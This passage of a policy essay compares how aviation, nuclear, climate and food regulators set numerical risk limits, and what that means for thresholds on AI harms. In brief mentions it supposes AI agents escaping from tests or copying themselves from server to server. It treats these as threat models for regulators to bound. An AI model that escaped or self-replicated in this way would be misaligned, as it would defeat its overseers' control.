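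Coverage of less central harms has changed more. Discrimination, persuasion, help with hacking, and thefts spread over a year have each been included in one version of a rule and dropped from the next. Since 2025, the definitions have been fairly stable for stakeholders who care mainly about mass death, while those who care about rights or democracy have had to defend the inclusion of those harms in every new draft.

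Even identical definitions can be applied differently. California's legislature has to vote to change its definitions, but New York gave its regulator the power to make rules about how the RAISE Act works in practice. If that regulator decides that thefts spread over a year are a "single incident" and a California court decides that they aren't, the two states' laws will again cover different outcomes.

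## How aviation and nuclear power fixed numerical limits

Unlike the drafters of AI rules, aviation regulators have kept the same limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour, since the 1970s. In the United States, it appears in the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe.

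In aviation, a failure is catastrophic if it would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A failure that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely normally counts too. Two deaths is a far lower threshold than the one in California's AI law, but it causes little argument, because most failures that could kill two people on an airliner could kill everyone on board. Raising the threshold to 20 deaths would probably reclassify few failures.

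| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

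### Where one in a billion came from

British regulators worked out the basis for the number in the 1960s, when they had to certify Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them. All system failures together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total for every new design proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

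$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The accident rate was a round figure, the 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. The calculation also used the existing level of safety as its standard. When the FAA adopted the approach in 1982, its main aim was to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. People can agree on that aim even if they disagree about how safe flying should be.

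Whether a limit of one in a billion per flight hour is strict depends on how many possible failures an aircraft has. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours for the fleet. A failure exactly at the limit would happen 0.075 times on average, so it would probably never happen. But 100 different failures, each at the limit and each causing a crash, would cause an average of 7.5 crashes, and if a modern aircraft had 1,000 of them, they would cause 75. The FAA has kept these figures because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, and it doesn't treat them as targets for the accident rate.

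### What surrounds the number, and what it leaves out

Manufacturers must also ensure that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen. This red line protects against the common mistake of assuming that failures are independent when calculating small probabilities. If two sensors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10 billion. If the same ice can block both, the chance that both fail could be close to 1 in 100,000.

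The FAA does not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also deliberately keeps the limit approximate because data on component failures are seldom precise, so a result of three in a billion can still pass.

The calculation leaves out much of what can bring down an airliner. The FAA excludes sabotage and doesn't consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. Separate rules cover engines that burst and propellers that throw off debris. For evacuation equipment, the agency couldn't define realistic scenarios in which to calculate a probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests.

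Specialists did most of the later work. The FAA asked its rulemaking advisory committee, whose members include manufacturers, airlines, unions and passenger groups, to help harmonise the American rules with the European ones. In 1998, one of the committee's working groups warned that the usual techniques might miss faults in highly integrated electronics and software. Another made recommendations in 2010, which the FAA used for its 2024 revision. That revision added the "hazardous" class, which European regulators had kept all along. These debates changed the methods and the classes but not the one-in-a-billion limit.

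### The 737 MAX and the wrong class

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly on two flights. The crews could not regain control, and 346 people died.

Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The pilots on the two flights had to work out what was wrong while several warnings were going off at once.

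Because Boeing classed the activation as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one, the probability limit was 10,000 times looser and the ban on single failures didn't apply. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, a design that depended on one sensor would have been unacceptable however reliable the sensor was. The accidents gave no reason to change the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures. They showed that a manufacturer can avoid a strict limit, even in good faith, by misjudging which failures it covers. In the terms of the basic guarantee, *e* was fine, but a poor model of how pilots behave had kept an outcome out of *C*.

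Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance accordingly emphasises that manufacturers should document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. Manufacturers still classify these failures, subject to the FAA's approval. They may still assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, but they must check both conditions, in a simulator if necessary.

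### A tenth of one per cent

American nuclear regulators had no accident record like aviation's to start from. The law required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025, there was no method for calculating the risk of the country's main type of reactor until 1975.

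Two early proposals for reactor safety used the same figure to set different limits, because they defined a serious accident differently. In 1973, government staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. In 1976, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts, proposed the same figure. The staff meant an accident that exceeded the radiation doses in the rules on where to build reactors, while the committee meant one as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

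After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, two official inquiries told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. Experts proposed very different limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested that a plant should add at most 1 in 100,000 to a person's yearly risk of death. Chauncey Starr, the founder of risk analysis whom Khlaaf and Myers West admire, proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million.

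The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with industry, public interest groups and universities. It published a proposal for public comment in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final policy in 1986. The policy has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
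- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Guidance for newer reactors translates these limits into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. Those figures imply that each year the average American has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer.

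Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. The NRC defended 0.1% as low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but added that a higher figure wouldn't necessarily pose a significant risk. Because the limit was set relative to dangers people already face, the agency didn't have to define safety in absolute terms. The drawback is that, as worded, the limit lets reactors be more dangerous if more Americans die in car crashes or from drug overdoses.

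The 1982 proposal averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. A circle with a 50-mile radius has 25 times the area of one with a 10-mile radius, so if people lived evenly across it and all the harm fell within 10 miles, the average risk would be 25 times smaller over the larger circle. Shortening the distance to 10 miles therefore tightened the limit without changing the 0.1%.

Neither objective limits the size of an accident. In 1985 the advisory committee pointed out that the cancer objective concerns individual risk, because it doesn't depend on how many people are affected. A plant next to a city and one in a desert can both pass with the same risk per person, though an accident near the city could kill far more people. The committee's 1980 proposal had given extra weight to larger accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that one accident causing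 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000 separate deaths. The NRC didn't adopt this weighting.

### From deaths to damaged cores

Engineers can't easily check a plant against a cancer rate 10 miles away, so the NRC also uses targets for events at the plant itself. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A large early release of radiation, one that could cause prompt harm before people nearby have been evacuated, should happen less than once in 100,000 years of operation. A plant that meets the first target will also meet the second if no more than one in ten cases of core damage leads to such a release.

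The NRC had first tried a stricter target of one "large release" in a million years. Its 1986 policy included the number but did not define the term. NRC staff spent several years on possible definitions, such as a release that could kill someone off the site. In 1993 they concluded that any of them would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve. They then gave up, with the Commission's approval, after the number had been accepted for seven years without a workable definition of which outcomes it covered.

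The calculated probabilities are also less reliable than they look. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. The original calculations put the likelihood of an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times that at Sequoyah, and a recalculation cut the ratio to two. A difference like that could determine whether a plant meets a target, even if its equipment has not changed.

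Cores have melted in five large power reactors worldwide, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a worse rate than the American target. The comparison is crude because designs and safety standards differed a good deal and the three Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, so it doesn't prove that American plants miss their target. It is still a reason not to take small calculated probabilities literally.

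### Tolerable but not acceptable

Britain's approach began with a public inquiry into plans for the Sizewell B power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted it, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because he thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. According to HSE, he had also found that the regulator's safety principles differed from the state electricity company's design criteria.

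The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It calls a risk tolerable if people will live with it for a benefit but expect others to keep reducing it, and acceptable if they will take it more or less as it is. This gives three regions. HSE refuses any risk above an upper limit, whatever the benefits, and asks for no further spending on risks below a lower limit. Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", taking the cost into account.

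| Yearly risk of death | What it means | HSE's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | The most that large groups accept in any British industry |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | None; HSE judged it broadly achievable |
| 1 in a million | Lower limit | Being electrocuted at home |

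The middle region lets people who want different limits work under the same rule. Someone who thinks a risk of 1 in 10,000 is far too high can still invoke the duty to reduce it, and an operator can argue that the next precaution costs too much. They will disagree about what is reasonably practicable, but they can argue about a particular pump or valve without reopening the whole question of safety.

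The deadline for comments was 6 May 1988, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1988), and HSE published all of them that November. Michael Barnes then examined the document at the public inquiry into the Hinkley Point C power station. He wanted the new station to pose a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 to any member of the public, ten times stricter than HSE's limit, and HSE adopted that figure for new nuclear stations in its 1992 revision. It rejected his proposal for a formal limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to workers, because an operator could change the average by counting more office staff or contractors. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Tolerability remains central to decisions at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates the industry.

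Limits for large accidents were harder to set. HSE compared a nuclear accident that would eventually kill 100 to 1,000 people with other disasters that Britain guards against, such as the overtopping of the Thames Barrier, for which the design limit was 1 in 1,000 per year. In 1988 it concluded that a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such a nuclear accident would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. The 1992 revision replaced this with a limit for each plant, because companies would propose new plants one at a time. But a limit per plant doesn't cap the total risk. If 50 plants each had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of such an accident, the country's chance would be about 1 in 2,000, five times the level HSE had called just tolerable.

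### Curves with a history

A risk curve deals with large accidents more directly. F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed one for reactors in 1967, measuring accidents by how much radioactive iodine they released. Engineers still call such curves Farmer diagrams. Most modern ones are based on deaths, and regulators commonly use them in nuclear energy and aviation.

Plotting the frequency of accidents against their consequences doesn't settle how high the limit curve should be. Around 1980, two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, offered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a choice of two curves. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, one allowed accidents that caused 100 cancer deaths, while the other allowed an average of 0.1 deaths. In 2020, the NRC endorsed an industry method for new types of reactor that plots the frequency of accidents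 against the radiation dose at the edge of the site. NRC staff warned that the curve is an aid to judgement, not a regulatory limit.

### Land, evacuation and dread

An accident can ruin a region without killing many people. More than 150,000 people left their homes after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japanese officials have linked over 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to hardship after the disaster, such as the strain of evacuation, and very few to radiation. The American health objectives cover only deaths from radiation, so they would exclude nearly all of this harm.

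The NRC has known about the gap from the start. Its advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and aquifers in 1980 but had no basis for a limit. In 1997, NRC staff noted that Chernobyl had shown how badly contamination can affect a society. In 2000, they considered adding a goal for contamination, decided that the calculations were too uncertain, and suggested a general statement about the environment instead. The Commission declined to issue the revised policy. After Fukushima, a majority of the advisory committee wanted to explore broader changes, but in 2013 the Commission chose only to update its cost-benefit guidance. It held that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as public health and safety.

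HSE would have liked to measure an accident's "total detriment", including land and buildings that nobody could use, but had no way to calculate it. It also took dread seriously, rather than treating it as a mistake for experts to correct. Radiation can cause cancer and harm unborn children without people feeling it or choosing to be exposed. About 40 people a year died from electricity in British homes, but people seemed to tolerate that more readily than a more insidious danger such as poisoning. HSE argued that society should decide whether to take major risks through public discussion and representative institutions, as it does with other large conflicts of interest.

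### What made the numbers last

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit has lasted since Concorde, and the NRC's policy statement did not change between 1986 and August 2025. This is partly because aircraft and reactors are bounded systems with known parts, so engineers can list what might go wrong. Regulators also tried to keep the systems that way. In 1992, HSE thought no one could justify claiming a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 per use for safety software, and it insisted on simpler hardware as a backup. It knew that a program could be mathematically proven to meet its specification, but warned that the specification might omit something needed to keep the plant safe.

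Accident data helped aviation much more than nuclear power. The world's airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a rate of one severe accident per million hours would soon show up in the records. For reactors, the NRC has to rely mostly on calculation, backed by records of how often pumps, valves and other parts fail.

Limits were also easier to set because one agency in each country had the authority to decide, and nearly everyone agreed that a crash or a radiation death was a harm to prevent. The agencies set no numerical limit for harms on which agreement was weaker, such as contaminated land.

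People also had less reason to fight over these numbers because none of them decided a case on its own. The NRC uses its goals to judge its regulations, and a plant that misses one doesn't automatically lose its licence. In aviation, meeting the number doesn't guarantee approval.

### The case for copying them

Khlaaf and Myers West, who fear that AI companies are loosening the limits, want society to set thresholds for AI as it did for nuclear power, through elected representatives, regulators and experts. HSE's two inquiries and published comments came close to that process and led to a stricter benchmark. Regulators set the aviation limit quite differently, by combining an accident rate with two rough assumptions. Starr's approach also fits poorly, because he wanted nuclear safety goals to rely heavily on the industry's interest in protecting its expensive plants, with the NRC filling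 the gaps.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for AI in defence and other safety-critical work, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason not to compare averages alone. An AI that makes half as many mistakes as people could still be more dangerous if all its copies make the same mistake on the same day. But aviation and nuclear regulators both based their limits on risks that people already lived with, and the human safety record is the obvious place to start for a job that people do now.

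The risk curves that ARIA wants for AI look feasible for a narrow system such as a grid controller, because engineers can list its possible failures and have records of past blackouts. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of parts from which to work out failures, and no AI disaster has been large enough to provide a data point at the severe end of the curve. As the NRC did with core damage, regulators could limit a more frequent event that comes before a disaster, such as agents escaping from a test. They would first need a workable definition of an escape, and the NRC struggled to define a large release.

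## How climate and food standards were set amid disagreement

In aviation and nuclear power, a single national agency could set the limits. Governments negotiating over climate change and food safety answer to no such agency, and they often disagree about the harm itself. Warming that one country could adapt to might put another under water, and a drug that American farmers use to produce lean pork is illegal in Europe.

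In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments first agreed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". The convention says that ecosystems must have time to adapt, food production must be secure and economies must be able to develop sustainably, but it doesn't specify how much warming is dangerous.

Chris Field, a scientist from the UN's climate panel (IPCC), later listed the questions the phrase left open. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), he told negotiators that they had to consider which impacts to avoid, in which future world, with what probability and for which stakeholders. These questions correspond closely to the outcome set *C*, the world model *M*, the probability limit *e* and the list of people whose thresholds count. Field added that the answer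 involves value judgements that science can't supply.

The vague wording let almost every country join. An oil exporter and an island state could both sign because neither had to concede anything about how much warming was too much, and the convention then gave them yearly meetings to debate it. But for 18 years governments had no official limit on warming. Global emissions grew faster between 2000 and 2010 than in any of the previous three decades. An earlier limit might not have prevented that, since the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air reached another record in 2025, long after governments had agreed on one. But it would have given everyone the same basis for calculating how far emissions had to fall.

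### Two degrees, with a date for reopening the question

The 2°C figure came from outside the negotiations. climatechange.ie's *How did we end up with a 2C climate limit?* traces it to the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who suggested it in the 1970s. European Union ministers adopted it as a target in 1996. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, call it a "boundary object" because scientists and politicians gave it different meanings. Wang uses the same term for AI safety.

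Small island states considered 2°C of warming a catastrophe. In December 2009, two days before the Copenhagen summit produced its accord, Grenada's prime minister, Tillman Thomas, spoke for an alliance of 44 island and coastal countries and asked other leaders to keep warming well below 1.5°C, Common Dreams (2015) reports. By one account of the final hours, Chinese delegates wanted to remove 1.5°C from the text, and President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives replied, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" The accord made 2°C the central goal and promised to consider 1.5°C, according to Climate Home News' *A brief history of the 1.5C target*.

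A year later, in Cancun, governments formally adopted the 2°C limit in a decision quoted in UNFCCC's *Relevant decisions of the COP and conclusions adopted by the subsidiary bodies* (2020). In the same decision, they ordered a review of whether the limit was adequate, to start in 2013, finish by 2015 and consider 1.5°C. In 2011 they agreed to hold further reviews at least every seven years. In effect, the island states accepted a limit they thought too high in return for a scheduled review that would consider the 1.5°C limit they wanted.

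Governments agreed at Cancun on a 2°C limit but not on how likely the world should be to stay below it, so scientists had to choose a probability. They calculated that the world would have a better than 66% chance of staying below 2°C if humanity's total carbon dioxide emissions since pre-industrial times stayed below 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Allowing for other greenhouse gases lowered that maximum to about 790 billion tonnes. A scientist from Britain's Hadley Centre presented scenarios with a 50% chance instead. Climate modellers were working with a one-in-three or one-in-two chance of failure, far higher than any aviation limit allows.

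### The review

More than 70 experts met government delegates in four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015. The delegates asked roughly 260 questions and received over 330 answers. Two facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, condensed the discussion into ten messages.

The facilitators proposed treating 2°C as a "defence line", an upper limit to defend while aiming for less warming, rather than a "guardrail" below which everyone would be safe. The effects of only 0.85°C of warming already exceeded many people's ability to adapt. The facilitators also warned that global averages can hide local dangers, since a risk that experts rate as moderate for the world may be severe for a particular coast.

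The experts said that the evidence on a 1.5°C limit was less robust, and that deciding when a risk becomes unacceptable is a value judgement. The present warming may be unsafe for a village that already faces severe damage. The experts also said that with a lower limit, up to half of the world's coral reefs might survive, sea level rise might stay below a metre, and most species could move fast enough to keep up with the changing climate.

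The facilitators also acknowledged the drawbacks of a stricter warming limit. Countries would have to cut emissions faster and rely more on removing carbon dioxide from the air, possibly by growing fuel crops on land that could produce food. Some of the necessary policies might slow poverty reduction. A stricter limit on warming could therefore make other harms more likely. The facilitators suggested that governments might take the precautionary route and keep warming as far below 2°C as possible.

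In June 2015, Saudi Arabia and others sidelined an agreement to inform the Paris agreement's drafters of these findings, according to *Remember the Science* (2015), an account by the campaign group Climate Action Network. But delegates had attended the sessions and could read the report. Climate Analytics (2015) reports that some 114 governments supported 1.5°C by halfway through the Paris summit that December. More than 100 vulnerable countries had already wanted it in 2009, so the total had not grown much, but support had spread beyond the small islands and the poorest countries.

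UNFCCC's *Periodic Review* calls the expert review a "contributing factor" in the stricter 1.5°C goal, which seems about right. The expert review gave supporters of that goal a deadline and an official document to quote, but they still had to build a coalition.

### Both limits in one sentence

In the Paris Agreement, governments committed to holding warming to "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. If warming peaked at 1.8°C, the world would have missed 1.5°C, but governments had promised only to try to meet that limit. People would also disagree about whether 1.8°C is "well below" 2°C. Negotiators could accept this wording because each side found its own limit in it, but it is too vague for an engineer to verify a system against.

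On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave the Paris Agreement's temperature goal a stricter meaning, although the text had not changed since 2015. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* explains that the court's 15 judges, in a unanimous advisory opinion, treated 1.5°C as the "primary temperature goal" and held that countries must make "adequate contributions" to meeting it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the judges relied on decisions the parties had made since the Agreement took effect, and recalled that even 1.5°C is not considered safe for most nations. The opinion is public and gives the judges' reasons. It isn't binding, but courts and campaigners can cite it.

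By late 2026, the 1.5°C limit was nearly out of reach. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) put average warming from January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 level. The figure for 2024 was 1.55°C. According to a Chinese news report, *1.5°C Warming Threshold 99% Breached* (Pan, 2026), the EU's Copernicus climate service estimated in November 2026 that the year as a whole had a more than 99% chance of exceeding 1.5°C. A single year above 1.5°C doesn't breach the Paris goal, which concerns long-term warming. But the UN's environment agency expects long-term warming to pass 1.5°C within years and wants countries to keep the overshoot small and short.

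The starting point for measuring warming is also uncertain, because the Paris text refers to "pre-industrial" levels without giving a date. Scientists usually use the second half of the 19th century, but a baseline from before 1850 would add about 0.2°C to the warming figure, raising 1.47°C to roughly 1.67°C.

Tightening the limit to 1.5°C was easy in Paris partly because governments, unlike the operator of a certified system, didn't have to show that they could meet it before they adopted it.

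### A vote on pork and beef

Two UN agencies set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write international food standards. Farmers feed the drug ractopamine to pigs and cattle to make them grow faster and leaner, and the commission's 185 members had to decide how much of the drug to allow in meat.

A Codex standard goes through up to eight steps, and governments comment along the way. For a drug, an independent panel, JECFA (the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives), first assesses the risk. Members adopt the standard at the last step, normally by consensus. They may vote only after making every effort to reach consensus. The chair judges whether they have done so, but members can overrule the chair.

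JECFA decided in 2004 that a person could safely consume up to 1 microgram of ractopamine per kilogram of body weight each day, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram person. The proposed limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney (UN News, 2012). JECFA estimated that a standard diet would provide about half of the safe amount at those limits. It reviewed the question in 2006 and 2010 and reached the same conclusion.

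Eleven members, including the United States, China, Brazil and the European Union, formed a group called "Friends of the Chair" to find a compromise, but failed. Both sides repeated the previous year's arguments at the 2011 session, according to the Commission's record, which the University of Reading reproduces. The United States then asked for a vote. The members voted 64 to 54 to hold a secret ballot, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012), and in that ballot decided not to vote on the limits.

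In July 2012, Ghana asked for a vote again. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members voted 92 to 41 to hold secret ballots, 68 to 64 to proceed and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. The last vote had seven abstentions and would have been a tie if one supporter had changed sides.

The way Codex counts votes mattered at least as much. The EU can vote on behalf of all its members that are present, which gave it 27 votes in 2011, while China had one. If the EU cast the same number against the limits in 2012, it accounted for about 40% of the opposing votes. Opponents argued that a standard without support from China and the EU would lack credibility, because the two together produced 70% of the world's pork and ate more than 70% of it.

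### Why evidence on toxicity did not settle it

China objected largely on factual grounds. Many Chinese people eat lungs and other offal, and Chinese experiments had measured residues in pig lungs. JECFA replied that people generally eat lung instead of other meat and that the estimated exposure was no cause for concern. It also accepted that China might need a separate limit for lung if people there ate a lot of it, according to a US paper published by the American Institute in Taiwan (2012). China said it could consider the standard once the risk assessment was complete and the safety issues were resolved, so better data might have persuaded it to accept the standard.

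The EU objected on both scientific and ethical grounds. In 2009 its food safety agency, EFSA, had found the evidence too weak to establish a safe dose, partly because the human study involved only six healthy men. JECFA's secretariat answered that EFSA had reviewed only the published assessment, not the original data. The EU also opposed giving drugs to healthy animals merely to make them grow. The Council of the EU's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a draft of ministers' conclusions, cites ethical concerns about animal health and welfare alongside scientific uncertainty.

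Measuring residues cannot refute an ethical objection, so someone who objects to how farmers treat the pigs would still have voted against the standard even if JECFA had proved that the meat was harmless to eat. Supporters of the limits also had values: they thought Codex should decide on science alone, and worried that rejecting JECFA's advice would weaken every later risk assessment. They wanted the outcome set to contain harm to people who eat the meat, which was all JECFA had assessed, while many opponents wanted it to cover animals and consumers' wishes as well.

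### The losers kept their rules

The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) reports that a European Commission spokesman said the EU would continue to ban imports of meat produced with ractopamine. In a statement reprinted in 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the EU said other opponents would also maintain their positions. European ministers considered asking for more controls, including separate ractopamine-free production lines in countries that used the drug and wanted to export meat to Europe.

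The United States had said before the vote that the standard wouldn't oblige any government to allow ractopamine on its own farms. But Codex standards carry legal weight through the World Trade Organization (WTO), which presumes that national food laws based on them are legitimate and may require a government with a stricter law to justify it scientifically. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that the vote made it easier for exporters to challenge bans in places such as China and the EU.

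An earlier dispute shows how expensive it can be to keep a rule stricter than the international standard. In 1995, Codex members voted 33 to 29 to adopt limits for growth hormones in beef, even though the EU banned those hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO, whose appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the EU hadn't based it on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban anyway, and in 1999 the United States imposed 100% tariffs on European goods worth about $117 million a year. The EU could afford the tariffs, but a small country that depends on one export might have had to drop its ban.

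### When consensus fails, and when voting does

Requiring consensus lets a determined minority delay a decision almost indefinitely. By 2012, proposed limits for rBST, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, had been waiting at Codex's final step since 1995. Supporters said no food safety questions remained, while opponents cited animal welfare and antibiotic resistance. The ractopamine vote ended a similar deadlock after two years, but the losing side still didn't adopt the standard. The United States, which had won, still said Codex should vote only in rare cases.

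A larger required majority would have made the result look more legitimate, but it would also have restored the deadlock. The 69 supporters were 50.7% of those who voted for or against, and a two-thirds rule would have required 91 votes. The EU ministers' draft suggested a large majority for any future vote. It also suggested more transparency, although the EU itself had requested the secret ballot.

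The draft also suggested that Codex should drop work early when members clearly won't agree. That would save effort, but it would also let opponents stop an investigation before anyone knows what it will find. In 2012 the EU and others opposed a JECFA assessment of zilpaterol, another growth drug, arguing that the EU would block consensus whatever the scientists concluded. The members ordered the assessment anyway, after a UN lawyer advised that the drug met the usual criteria. Consensus failed, as the EU had predicted, and in 2023 Codex adopted limits for zilpaterol by another vote.

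Governments at the climate talks cannot settle disagreements by vote because they have never adopted the voting rule in their draft rules of procedure. At the 2025 summit, the presidency again proposed applying the draft without that rule, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Belém Climate Change Conference* (2025). Decisions therefore need consensus, and what counts as consensus depends on the chair. In Cancun in 2010, the Mexican president of the talks declared the decisions, including the 2°C limit, adopted even though Bolivia objected that they were too weak.

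Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya failed to agree on its main political text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They were writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. After the previous summit, critics quoted by Dawn had blamed countries such as Saudi Arabia and Russia for blocking a fossil fuel phase-out from its text, and one called for majority voting. The governments in Antalya did adopt decisions on finance and adaptation, but they couldn't agree on an agenda item about how the talks make decisions and postponed it to the next session.

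A majority vote might have produced a text that named fossil fuels, but the ractopamine case suggests that the outvoted countries would have kept drilling. They might also have stopped attending the climate talks.

### Reviews that cannot change the limit

A review helps the losing side only if it can change the limit. In 2019, governments agreed that the second climate review would not alter or redefine the temperature goal. The review ended in 2022 and left the goal unchanged. In 2024, governments began discussing whether to hold any more reviews, and they were due to continue at the 2025 summit.

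The island states may have had good reason to accept this restriction. In 2010 they wanted to tighten the existing limit, so a review could only help them. After 2015 they had 1.5°C in the text, and with warming close to that level, another review could have led governments to raise the limit. A scheduled review therefore appeals most to whoever is unhappy with the present limit. To keep both sides interested, governments could allow tightening by a simple decision but require much broader agreement for loosening.

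The expert bodies also needed someone willing to act on their findings. The climate experts were probably more persuasive than JECFA because they said which part of the question was a value judgement, and because delegates from every side could question them in person. JECFA had the more precise answer, but three assessments did not persuade governments that were objecting to something else. That problem had been hidden by Codex members' agreement that the organisation should protect consumers' health and ensure fair trade. Many members also wanted it to consider "other factors" besides science, and they had never settled how much those should count.

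Countries could live with their disagreement over ractopamine because each had the right to keep a stricter rule. Inspectors can test meat at the border, so Europeans could avoid the drug while Americans went on using it. Separate rules work only for harms that stay within a country or that a country can keep out. The Maldives can adopt a limit of 1.5°C and cut its emissions to zero, but how far the sea rises around it will depend on what other countries emit.

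## Whether one specification can be agreed in advance

Separate national rules may be enough for a product like pork, but they can't keep out an engineered virus or an AI agent that copies itself from server to server. Governments need to agree on one specification for such harms, preferably before anyone runs a system that could cause them. Some researchers argue that nobody can write one, even in principle, while others think it's possible if the list of forbidden outcomes is short enough.

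### An impossibility proof that assumes its conclusion

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues from information theory that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let *O* be the true classification of outcomes as harmful or harmless, and *I* the information in the specification. The entropy *H(O)* measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about an outcome's label before looking at the specification. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information *I(O; I)* measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. According to Young's theorem, some always remains:

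$$I(O; I) < H(O)$$

In the proof, Young reasons that *O* contains information the specification lacks, because *O* is external to it. But a perfect specification would determine *O* completely, which would make the two quantities equal. These statements contradict each other, so Young concludes that the specification cannot be perfect.

Young's first step is mistaken because a document can contain a perfect copy of something outside it. Suppose a hospital board lists four equally likely outcomes and declares two of them harmful. *H(O)* is then 1 bit. If an engineer copies the list into the specification, anyone who reads it can label all four outcomes correctly. The mutual information is therefore also 1 bit, although the theorem requires it to be less. The argument works only if we already assume that the specification lacks something, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

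Young also defines "semantic entropy", which measures how much people differ over the meaning of a word. If half of them take "harm" to mean physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter economic damage, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment when it is above zero. Young supports this by treating uncertainty about harm as proof of a gap in the specification, but the hospital example had one bit of uncertainty and no gap.

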